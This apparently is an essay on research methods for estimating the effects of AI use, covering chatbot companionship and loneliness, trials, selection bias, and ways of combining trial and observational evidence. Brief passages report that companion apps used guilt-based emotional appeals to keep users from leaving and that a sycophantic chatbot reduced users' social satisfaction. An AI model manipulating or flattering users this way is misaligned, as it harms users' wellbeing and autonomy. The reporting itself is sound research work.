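A single survey can't distinguish whether chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots (reverse causation). To see which came first, Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who used them more also tended to feel more isolated later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, low connection predicted more chatbot use, but use did not significantly predict lower connection.

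These studies use earlier wellbeing as the pretest, but they measure it with noise, so adjusting for it leaves part of the original gap between heavy and light users, which then looks like harm. A single question is usually noisier than a long questionnaire, so it leaves more of the gap. That could explain why Folk and Dunn found a link from use to loneliness with a single question but not with a longer questionnaire, although questionnaire scores might also change too slowly to show a real effect within four months.

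Even a perfect pretest can't account for events that happen after it, such as the start of a busy project that leads developers to adopt AI. If someone downloads Replika in the month her partner dies, a difference-in-differences analysis would attribute her grief to the app. One of the 18 users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had modelled a chatbot on a late partner. However, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that breakups and other major life events in Folk and Dunn's survey were not followed by more chatbot use. That makes the problem less likely among occasional users, but the finding may not apply to people who write about "my Replika", who are a much narrower group.

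The Character.AI study followed users for a year, but its evidence about timing is weaker than that suggests. The indirect link between early use and later wellbeing is the product of two others: heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users a year later had lower wellbeing. The second link comes from one survey, so low wellbeing could have caused the use. Zhang and colleagues also measured time spent with other people only at the end, so their finding that heavy users spent less of it has the same problem. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more, without the chatbots having caused any of it.

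The study also lost 743 of its 1,182 participants. About 700 of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, apparently for reasons that had little to do with chatbots. But the participants who came back had been less happy at the start than those who didn't, and had used Character.AI less. If heavy users who were doing well stopped answering surveys while heavy users who were doing badly continued, the people who returned would show a link between heavy use and low wellbeing even if the full group had none.

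Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts for it. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their later wellbeing. They mainly used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific. This number was a good predictor of who returned, but people who do a lot of paid surveys at home may also spend less time with others, in which case the correction would add bias.

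### Newer trials

Several trials have varied the chatbot's behavior. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, compared with a separate group who had a single conversation.

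Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people in all. Over three weeks, a chatbot that habitually agreed with its users left them less satisfied with their real social lives. The researchers assigned the chatbot's style at random, so reverse causation can't explain the result. But this result compares two styles of chatbot, so it doesn't show how either compares with using no chatbot.

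Trials that do include a group without AI have had mixed results. De Freitas reviews one in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, though the relief did not grow over a week of daily use. In another, students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt better than students who didn't. In a third, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the two people had first met briefly in person.

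In the most informative trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01). The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The longer pause had no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after it ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

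More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). Dropout could explain the whole effect only if the extra people missing from the one-day group would have improved by about 0.7 SD more than those who stayed, which seems unlikely. Expectations are harder to rule out because participants knew how long they had given up AI. Those who went without it for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected to people and answered accordingly.

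This trial also provides a check on the link between minutes and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. If time with AI makes people lonelier, giving it up should help heavy users most. Zhao and colleagues found that people's usual daily time with AI made almost no difference to the effect of giving it up. The estimate is imprecise and relies on self-reported time, but it gives some reason to suspect that the link with minutes reflects differences in who talks longest rather than an effect of the time itself. However, people who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping. That could mean harm builds up slowly, or that early adopters differ from other users.

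### Why the disagreement may not be bias

Selection bias probably explains part of the difference between the results of the Replika trial and those of the Reddit and Character.AI studies, but the studies also estimate different things. Participants in the Replika trial spent about 3.5 hours with the app in total. Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour a day spends over 180 hours a year with it, about 50 times as long.

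The studies differ in their participants as much as in the dose. Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika participants who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing. Few of the volunteers were therefore like the committed users in the other two studies. Suppose one in ten people becomes attached to a companion and ends up 0.5 SD lonelier, while the rest are unaffected. The average effect would be 0.05 SD, far too small for the trial to detect, and a study of committed users could still correctly find serious harm.

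The effect sizes don't clearly conflict either. The indirect links in the Character.AI study are far smaller than the effects that the Replika trial could have missed. They are also smaller than 0.10, the smallest effect of interest in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. The Reddit result is harder to compare, because nobody knows how a rise of half a percentage point in lonely posts translates into a score on a loneliness questionnaire.

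Zhao and colleagues' trial covers existing users, but it can't settle the matter either. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude many people who are deeply attached to a companion.

### Paying committed users to stop

Yuan and colleagues write that randomizing the use of AI companions is "neither practical nor ethical". The Replika trial shows that researchers can randomly assign volunteers to use a companion for a short time. They can't assign anyone to a year-long attachment, but they could recruit people who already have one and pay a random half of them to pause their use.

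Such a trial could enrol people who have used a companion app for at least half an hour a day for several months. Researchers would first survey them every week for two months, which would give a much more reliable pretest than a single questionnaire. They would then randomly assign some participants to stop using the app for two months and the rest to stop for only a few days. If the researchers compared only final loneliness scores, they would need almost 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.10 SD with 80% power. They would need fewer than 600 if they adjusted for the earlier surveys and those surveys predicted later loneliness with a correlation of 0.8.

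To check observational methods as well, the researchers would also follow a second set of similar users without paying them to stop. Some will quit anyway, as 108 of the 439 returning Character.AI users had. An analyst who hasn't seen the trial's results could compare those who quit with similar people who carried on, adjusting for earlier loneliness. The trial's estimate and the analyst's would then cover the same app, outcome and period. A large gap between them would probably be due to selection bias, for instance because people quit when they find a partner.

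A low payment attracts only people who can easily do without their companion. Researchers could offer randomly chosen amounts, such as $40 or $150 a week, and see whether the effect changes when people who are more attached agree to take part. They would also need to separate the effect of living without a companion from the pain of losing one. De Freitas reports that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. Loneliness might therefore rise in the first weeks of a pause and fall later, so researchers could draw the wrong conclusion from a two-week trial.

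Some people should not take part in a trial that pays them to stop using a chatbot. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent them from killing themselves. A gentler trial could change the app instead. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional appeals, such as guilt, when users tried to leave, and experiments showed that these appeals kept people talking longer. A company could switch off the appeals for a random half of its users, which would reduce their time in the app without taking the companion away. Comparing loneliness in the two halves would estimate the effect of the change, though some of that effect might come from users no longer being made to feel guilty rather than from spending less time with the chatbot.

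## How can a small trial correct a large observational dataset?

A trial of a few hundred people usually gives an imprecise estimate of AI's effect, and its participants may differ from most people who use AI. A company's records can cover millions of people, but those people chose whether to use AI. A researcher with both can check the records against the trial before relying on them, use the trial to estimate and subtract the records' bias, or average the two estimates.

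### Checking the records before extending them

In benchmarking, a researcher first tries to reproduce a trial's result with observational data. If that works, she uses the same data and methods for questions the trial couldn't answer, such as the effects over a longer period or on people who weren't in the trial.

The records usually contain a different mix of people from the trial, so an analyst has to adjust for that before comparing the estimates. Suppose a trial finds that a coding assistant raises output by 20% for junior developers and 5% for senior ones, and that 80% of its participants are junior. The trial's average is 17%. If only 30% of the developers in a company's records are junior, the trial implies an average of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5% for that company. An observational estimate of 17% from those records would therefore be a poor match, even though it equals the trial's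 average.

Dahabreh, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized trials and their observational emulations*, set out the general version. Let Y be the outcome, X the covariates and A whether someone had AI, with S = 1 for people in the trial and S = 0 for people in the records. For each value a of A, the researcher compares two averages:

from the records: E[ E[Y | X, S = 0, A = a] | S = 0 ]

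from the trial: E[ E[Y | X, S = 1, A = a] | S = 0 ]

The inner average is the mean outcome among people with the same covariates and treatment. The outer average weights those means by how common each set of covariates is in the records. The two lines therefore describe the same mix of people and differ only in the source of the outcomes.

The comparison is fair only if people who joined the trial would have had the same outcomes, on average, as people with the same covariates who didn't join. That condition probably fails when the keenest AI users decline to join, as in METR's second trial. Dahabreh and colleagues show that when the trial and observational results differ, we can't tell from the data whether the observational estimate is biased or the trial's participants were unusual. A match is encouraging but not conclusive. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* points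 out that both estimates could be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction.

Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*, using a heart attack treatment in which doctors suck out the clot while opening a blocked artery. A Scandinavian trial had found that the treatment made little difference to the risk of dying within a year (a ratio of 0.94, 95% interval 0.78 to 1.15). The researchers applied nearly the same entry rules to 18,222 other patients in a Swedish heart registry and got a ratio of 1.09 (0.96 to 1.24). They counted the check as a success because doctors would have made the same decision on either result. When they extended the follow-up to three years, they again found no clear difference (1.07, 0.98 to 1.17).

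The one-year results from the registry and the trial are compatible, but the registry could still have exaggerated the risk by 20% or 30%. Combining the two standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.92 to 1.46 for the registry's ratio divided by the trial's.

Agreement across all patients is also weak evidence that the estimates for particular groups are right. Among women in the registry, the risk of death was 27% higher with the treatment (6% to 51%). Matthews and colleagues suggest that the size of patients' clots might explain this, because doctors took it into account and the researchers had no data on it. A company could be misled in the same way if it benchmarks its records on all staff and then uses them to estimate AI's effect on new graduates.

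A trial can change who gets the treatment. After this one, Swedish doctors largely reserved the procedure for patients with large clots. The researchers therefore analysed the years before and after the trial separately, and found no difference in deaths or heart attacks in either period. If a well-publicised trial found that AI mainly helps novices, managers might give it to novices first. A method that had reproduced the trial's result on older records could then fail on newer ones.

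### Learning the bias and subtracting it

When the estimates don't match, the researcher can try to correct the records instead of discarding them. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, write the effect for people with covariates x as:

effect(x) = observational difference(x) + correction(x)

Analysts first estimate the observational difference from the large dataset with any standard method. They then fit a simple curve, such as a straight line, to the gap between the trial's results and what the large dataset predicts for the trial's participants. They use this curve to correct the estimates for everyone in the large dataset.

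In an invented example, a trial covers only developers with up to four years of experience, while the records cover all of them:

| Years of experience | Gain from AI in the records | Gain from AI in the trial | Correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 22% | −8 |
| 4 | 26% | 14% | −12 |
| 10 | 24% | no data | −18, if the line continues |

The correction grows by one point per year of experience, so the corrected gain for developers with ten years is 24% − 18% = 6%. But if the bias stops growing after year four, the correction stays at 12 points and the corrected gain is 24% − 12% = 12%. Neither dataset can show which is right, because nobody in the trial had ten years of experience.

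The method therefore works only if the bias follows a simple pattern that continues outside the trial, and if people in the trial respond to AI as similar people elsewhere do. Observational studies usually assume that the records contain no hidden bias. Kallus and colleagues argue that their own assumption is weaker, because a correction of zero is one of the lines the method can fit. That is true, but a badly extrapolated correction can still make a good observational estimate worse.

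The researchers tested the method on 4,218 pupils from Tennessee's randomized trial of small classes. To create a biased dataset, they removed the better-scoring half of the small-class pupils, which made small classes look harmful. They kept a separate, unbiased sample of pupils from rural and inner-city schools to learn the correction, and hid the type of area from the analysis. The corrected estimates were more accurate than estimates from either dataset alone. However, they removed the better-scoring half in every type of area, so the bias was probably similar everywhere. This makes extrapolation easier than it would be with real selection.

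With enough trials, researchers can learn corrections for whole studies instead of individuals. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) used 2,226 advertising trials at Meta to train a model that predicts an ad campaign's true effect from facts about the campaign, including some that would make poor covariates in an ordinary analysis, such as how many buyers had just clicked on the ad. In campaigns outside the training data, the predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in effects per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's usual method, which credits the ad with any purchase within a week of a click.

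The model needed many trials to be that accurate. It accounted for only 37% of the variation with 50 trials, and 72% with 400. Nobody has published hundreds of comparable trials of AI tools. A cruder practice in advertising is to divide one trial's result by the observational estimate and apply that ratio to every later campaign. Multiplying AI survey answers by a factor from METR's first trial would be the same shortcut.

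### Allowing for bias of unknown size

Often there is no trial of the right tool or the right people. Past within-study comparisons can still show how large the bias in a similar observational study tends to be, and the researcher can add that to the uncertainty:

total variance = sampling variance + bias variance

Suppose a large observational study finds that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD, with a standard error of 0.03. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.36. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (Zurovac, Cook and colleagues, 2021) used a Bayesian analysis to estimate the spread of the bias, which was 0.10 SD for studies with a pretest, a local comparison group and rich covariates, and 0.31 SD for studies with none of them. If the tutor study has all three, its total standard error is √(0.03² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.10, and the interval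 widens to about 0.10 to 0.50. If it has none, the interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.91, so we can't tell whether the tutor helps. Ten times as many pupils would barely narrow either interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the bias.

These intervals assume that the bias averages zero. For studies with none of the features, the Bayesian analysis estimated an average bias of −0.10 SD, which would move the centre of the wider interval from 0.30 to 0.40. The intervals also assume that biases found mostly in studies of schools apply to studies of AI, which is doubtful for tools that individual workers choose.

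Now suppose a small trial of the same tutor finds an effect of 0.10 SD, with a standard error of 0.10. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, derive the best weight for averaging the two. For a single effect it is:

weight on the observational estimate = trial variance ÷ (trial variance + observational sampling variance + bias²)

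The researcher doesn't know the bias, but she can put in its expected square, which is 0.10² if the bias averages zero and has a spread of 0.10. The weight is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0009 + 0.01) ≈ 0.48. The combined estimate is 0.10 + 0.48 × (0.30 − 0.10) ≈ 0.20, with a standard error of 0.07. The result depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Assumed spread of the bias (SD) | Observational 95% interval | Combined estimate (standard error) |
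|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.28 (0.03) |
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 (0.07) |
| 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.14 (0.09) |
| 0.31 | −0.31 to 0.91 | 0.12 (0.10) |

If researchers ignore bias, the large study overwhelms the trial. With a spread of 0.31, the large study adds almost nothing to it.

Rosenman and colleagues avoid assuming a spread by replacing the formula's denominator with the squared gap between the two estimates. Here the squared gap is 0.04, so the weight is 0.25 and the combined estimate is 0.15. But a single gap is a very noisy measure of the bias. Their proof that this method has a smaller expected error than the trial alone requires at least four subgroups with separate estimates, and more if some of the estimates are much noisier than others. The guarantee applies to the error across all subgroups combined, so the estimate for one subgroup could get worse.

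Averaging also requires that both studies estimate the same effect in each subgroup. *Incorporating Both Randomized and Observational Data into a Single Analysis* (Kaizar, 2015) describes a case where they did not. The US Food and Drug Administration combined 24 trials and found that newer antidepressants roughly doubled young people's risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The trials tended to exclude young people who were already suicidal, and no participant died by suicide. Two studies of insurance claims looked at suicide attempts and found no significant link with the drugs. An average of these results wouldn't describe the drugs' effect on any particular outcome. The same problem would arise from averaging a chatbot trial that used loneliness questionnaires with a study of psychiatric emergencies.

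### Inviting people at random

A company can get a randomized estimate without making anyone work without AI. Suppose 40% of its staff already use an AI tool, and it invites a randomly chosen half of all staff to try it. Use in the invited half rises to 70%, and that half's output is 3% higher than the other half's. The effect on the people the invitation moved is:

3% ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) = 10%

Of every 100 people invited, 40 would have used the tool anyway and 30 still don't use it. The invitation changed nothing for those 70, so the whole gain must come from the other 30, and dividing the average gain per person invited by 0.3 gives the average gain for those 30. The same division turned the effect of access to Microsoft 365 Copilot into an effect of regular use. It assumes that the invitation affects output only through use of the tool and doesn't discourage anyone from using it.

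The first assumption is easy to break. If the invitation comes with a training day that raises everyone's output by 1%, even among people who never open the tool, then AI accounts for only 2 points of the 3% gain, and its true effect is 2 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 6.7%. Such errors are much larger when the invitation is weak. If it had raised use by only 5 points, the same training day would have added 20 points to the estimate. An invitation should therefore persuade people to use the tool without helping their work in any other way, for example by combining a reminder with a one-click installation.

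The 10% estimate applies only to compliers, the people whose decision to use AI depended on the invitation. Kaizar notes that this differs from the average effect in the whole sample. Suppose AI users who got no invitation produce 25% more than similar non-users who also got none. The 15-point difference from the randomized estimate could be selection bias, or people who adopted AI without prompting might gain more from it. The company could try invitations of different strengths to see whether the effect changes as more reluctant people join, but it would learn nothing about the 40% who use AI whether or not anyone invites them.

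### When no trial exists

Researchers can look for bias without randomization by using a negative control, an outcome that AI could not affect but that the suspected hidden cause would affect. Suppose pupils who use an AI maths tutor score 0.25 SD higher in maths than similar pupils who don't, and 0.10 SD higher in history. The tutor doesn't teach history, so the difference in history scores suggests that its users are more motivated or have better schools.

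Subtracting the 0.10 to get an effect of 0.15 is right only if the hidden cause raises both scores equally. If motivation matters twice as much for maths, the bias is 0.20 and the tutor's effect is 0.05. The tutor might also affect history scores by freeing time for history homework. Even if the users had scored no higher in history, they could still have had an advantage specific to maths, such as a parent who is an engineer. The best negative control shares as many causes with the main outcome as possible. Demirer and colleagues applied the same logic when they used coding tools without AI as placebos, but they replaced the treatment instead of the outcome.

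Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple model where the cause is either present or absent:

bias = effect of the hidden cause on the outcome × difference in how common it is among users and non-users

Suppose the observational estimate is 0.30 SD, but enthusiastic pupils may be more likely to use the tutor. If enthusiasm raises scores by 0.50 SD, it would have to be 60 percentage points more common among users than non-users to explain the whole result, for example 80% against 20%. If the difference were 20 points, the bias would be 0.10 SD and the tutor's effect would be 0.20 SD.

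Researchers often judge whether such a cause is plausible by comparing it with the covariates they measured. If the strongest covariate shifts the estimate by 0.05 SD, a hidden cause would have to shift it six times as much to explain all 0.30 SD. This comparison is less reassuring when a dataset contains only weak covariates, such as the demographic ones in the experiment by Shadish and colleagues.

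A more general version limits how wrong the estimated chance of treatment can be. Rosenman and colleagues use a number called Γ, the largest ratio allowed between someone's true odds of being treated and the odds estimated from the measured covariates. With Γ = 2, a developer with an estimated 50% chance of adopting AI could have a true chance from 33% to 67%. The researcher calculates the worst possible bias at each value of Γ and finds the value at which her conclusion would change.

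When there is also a trial, they work backwards from the weight their method gives the observational estimate to find the Γ it implies. A value of 1.01 would mean the weight makes sense only if the records had almost no hidden bias. Most analysts would not believe that, and could then choose a more realistic Γ or use the trial alone.

### How long does a correction last?

A correction can be out of date by the time it is published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so the figures may not hold for the whole field.

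An old trial can't show what a new model does, but its estimate of selection bias may still be useful. Suppose that last year the observational estimate for a tool was 0.30 SD and the trial's was 0.10 SD, which implies a bias of 0.20 SD. If this year's observational estimate is 0.50 SD, subtracting the old bias gives an estimated effect of 0.30 SD for the new model. This works even if AI's effect has changed, as long as the amount by which users and non-users would have differed without the tool has stayed the same. Iacono similarly suggests that findings about people and institutions often stay informative for longer than findings about what a model can do.

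But the difference between users and non-users probably does change. The first people to use a tool may be the keenest workers in the company, and once nearly everyone uses it, the remaining non-users may be people whose jobs don't suit it. If each new model shifts the bias by an unpredictable amount with a spread of 0.05 SD, four releases add 0.05 × √4 = 0.10 SD of uncertainty. The standard error of the corrected estimate then rises from about 0.11 to 0.15. If all four shifts were in the same direction, they could add up to 0.20 SD, as much as the correction itself.

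Advertising provides some evidence on how quickly corrections become outdated. When Gordon and colleagues used their model to predict results for campaign years missing from its training data, the share of variation it accounted for fell by 21.3 percentage points, even with thousands of trials from a single platform. AI tools have probably changed faster than advertising did, so a correction based on one trial of last year's AI model should have a wide margin of error.

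Companies could avoid relying on old corrections by continually running small randomized trials. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes that advertisers do this for every audience they target, so that ordinary marketing keeps producing new trial results. An AI company with a million users could withhold each new model from a random 10,000 for two weeks. The estimate of the model's effect would have a standard error of about 0.01 SD.

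To estimate the effect of the latest model against no AI, the company could take the result of an older trial that had a group without AI and add the gain from each model released since. If the older trial found an effect of 0.10 SD and the next four models added 0.05, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, the total would be 0.24 SD. If the trial's standard error was also 0.10 and each gain's was 0.01, the total's standard error would be √(0.10² + 4 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.10, hardly more than the trial's.

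This requires the original trial and the later ones to cover similar people and the same outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the model version during a trial, so that it is clear which model the result describes. Standard sets of tasks would make it easier to keep the outcome the same, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* that researchers were developing them as a solution. Adding up the gains becomes less reliable as people use newer models for work they never gave to the older ones, because the gains then come from different tasks.
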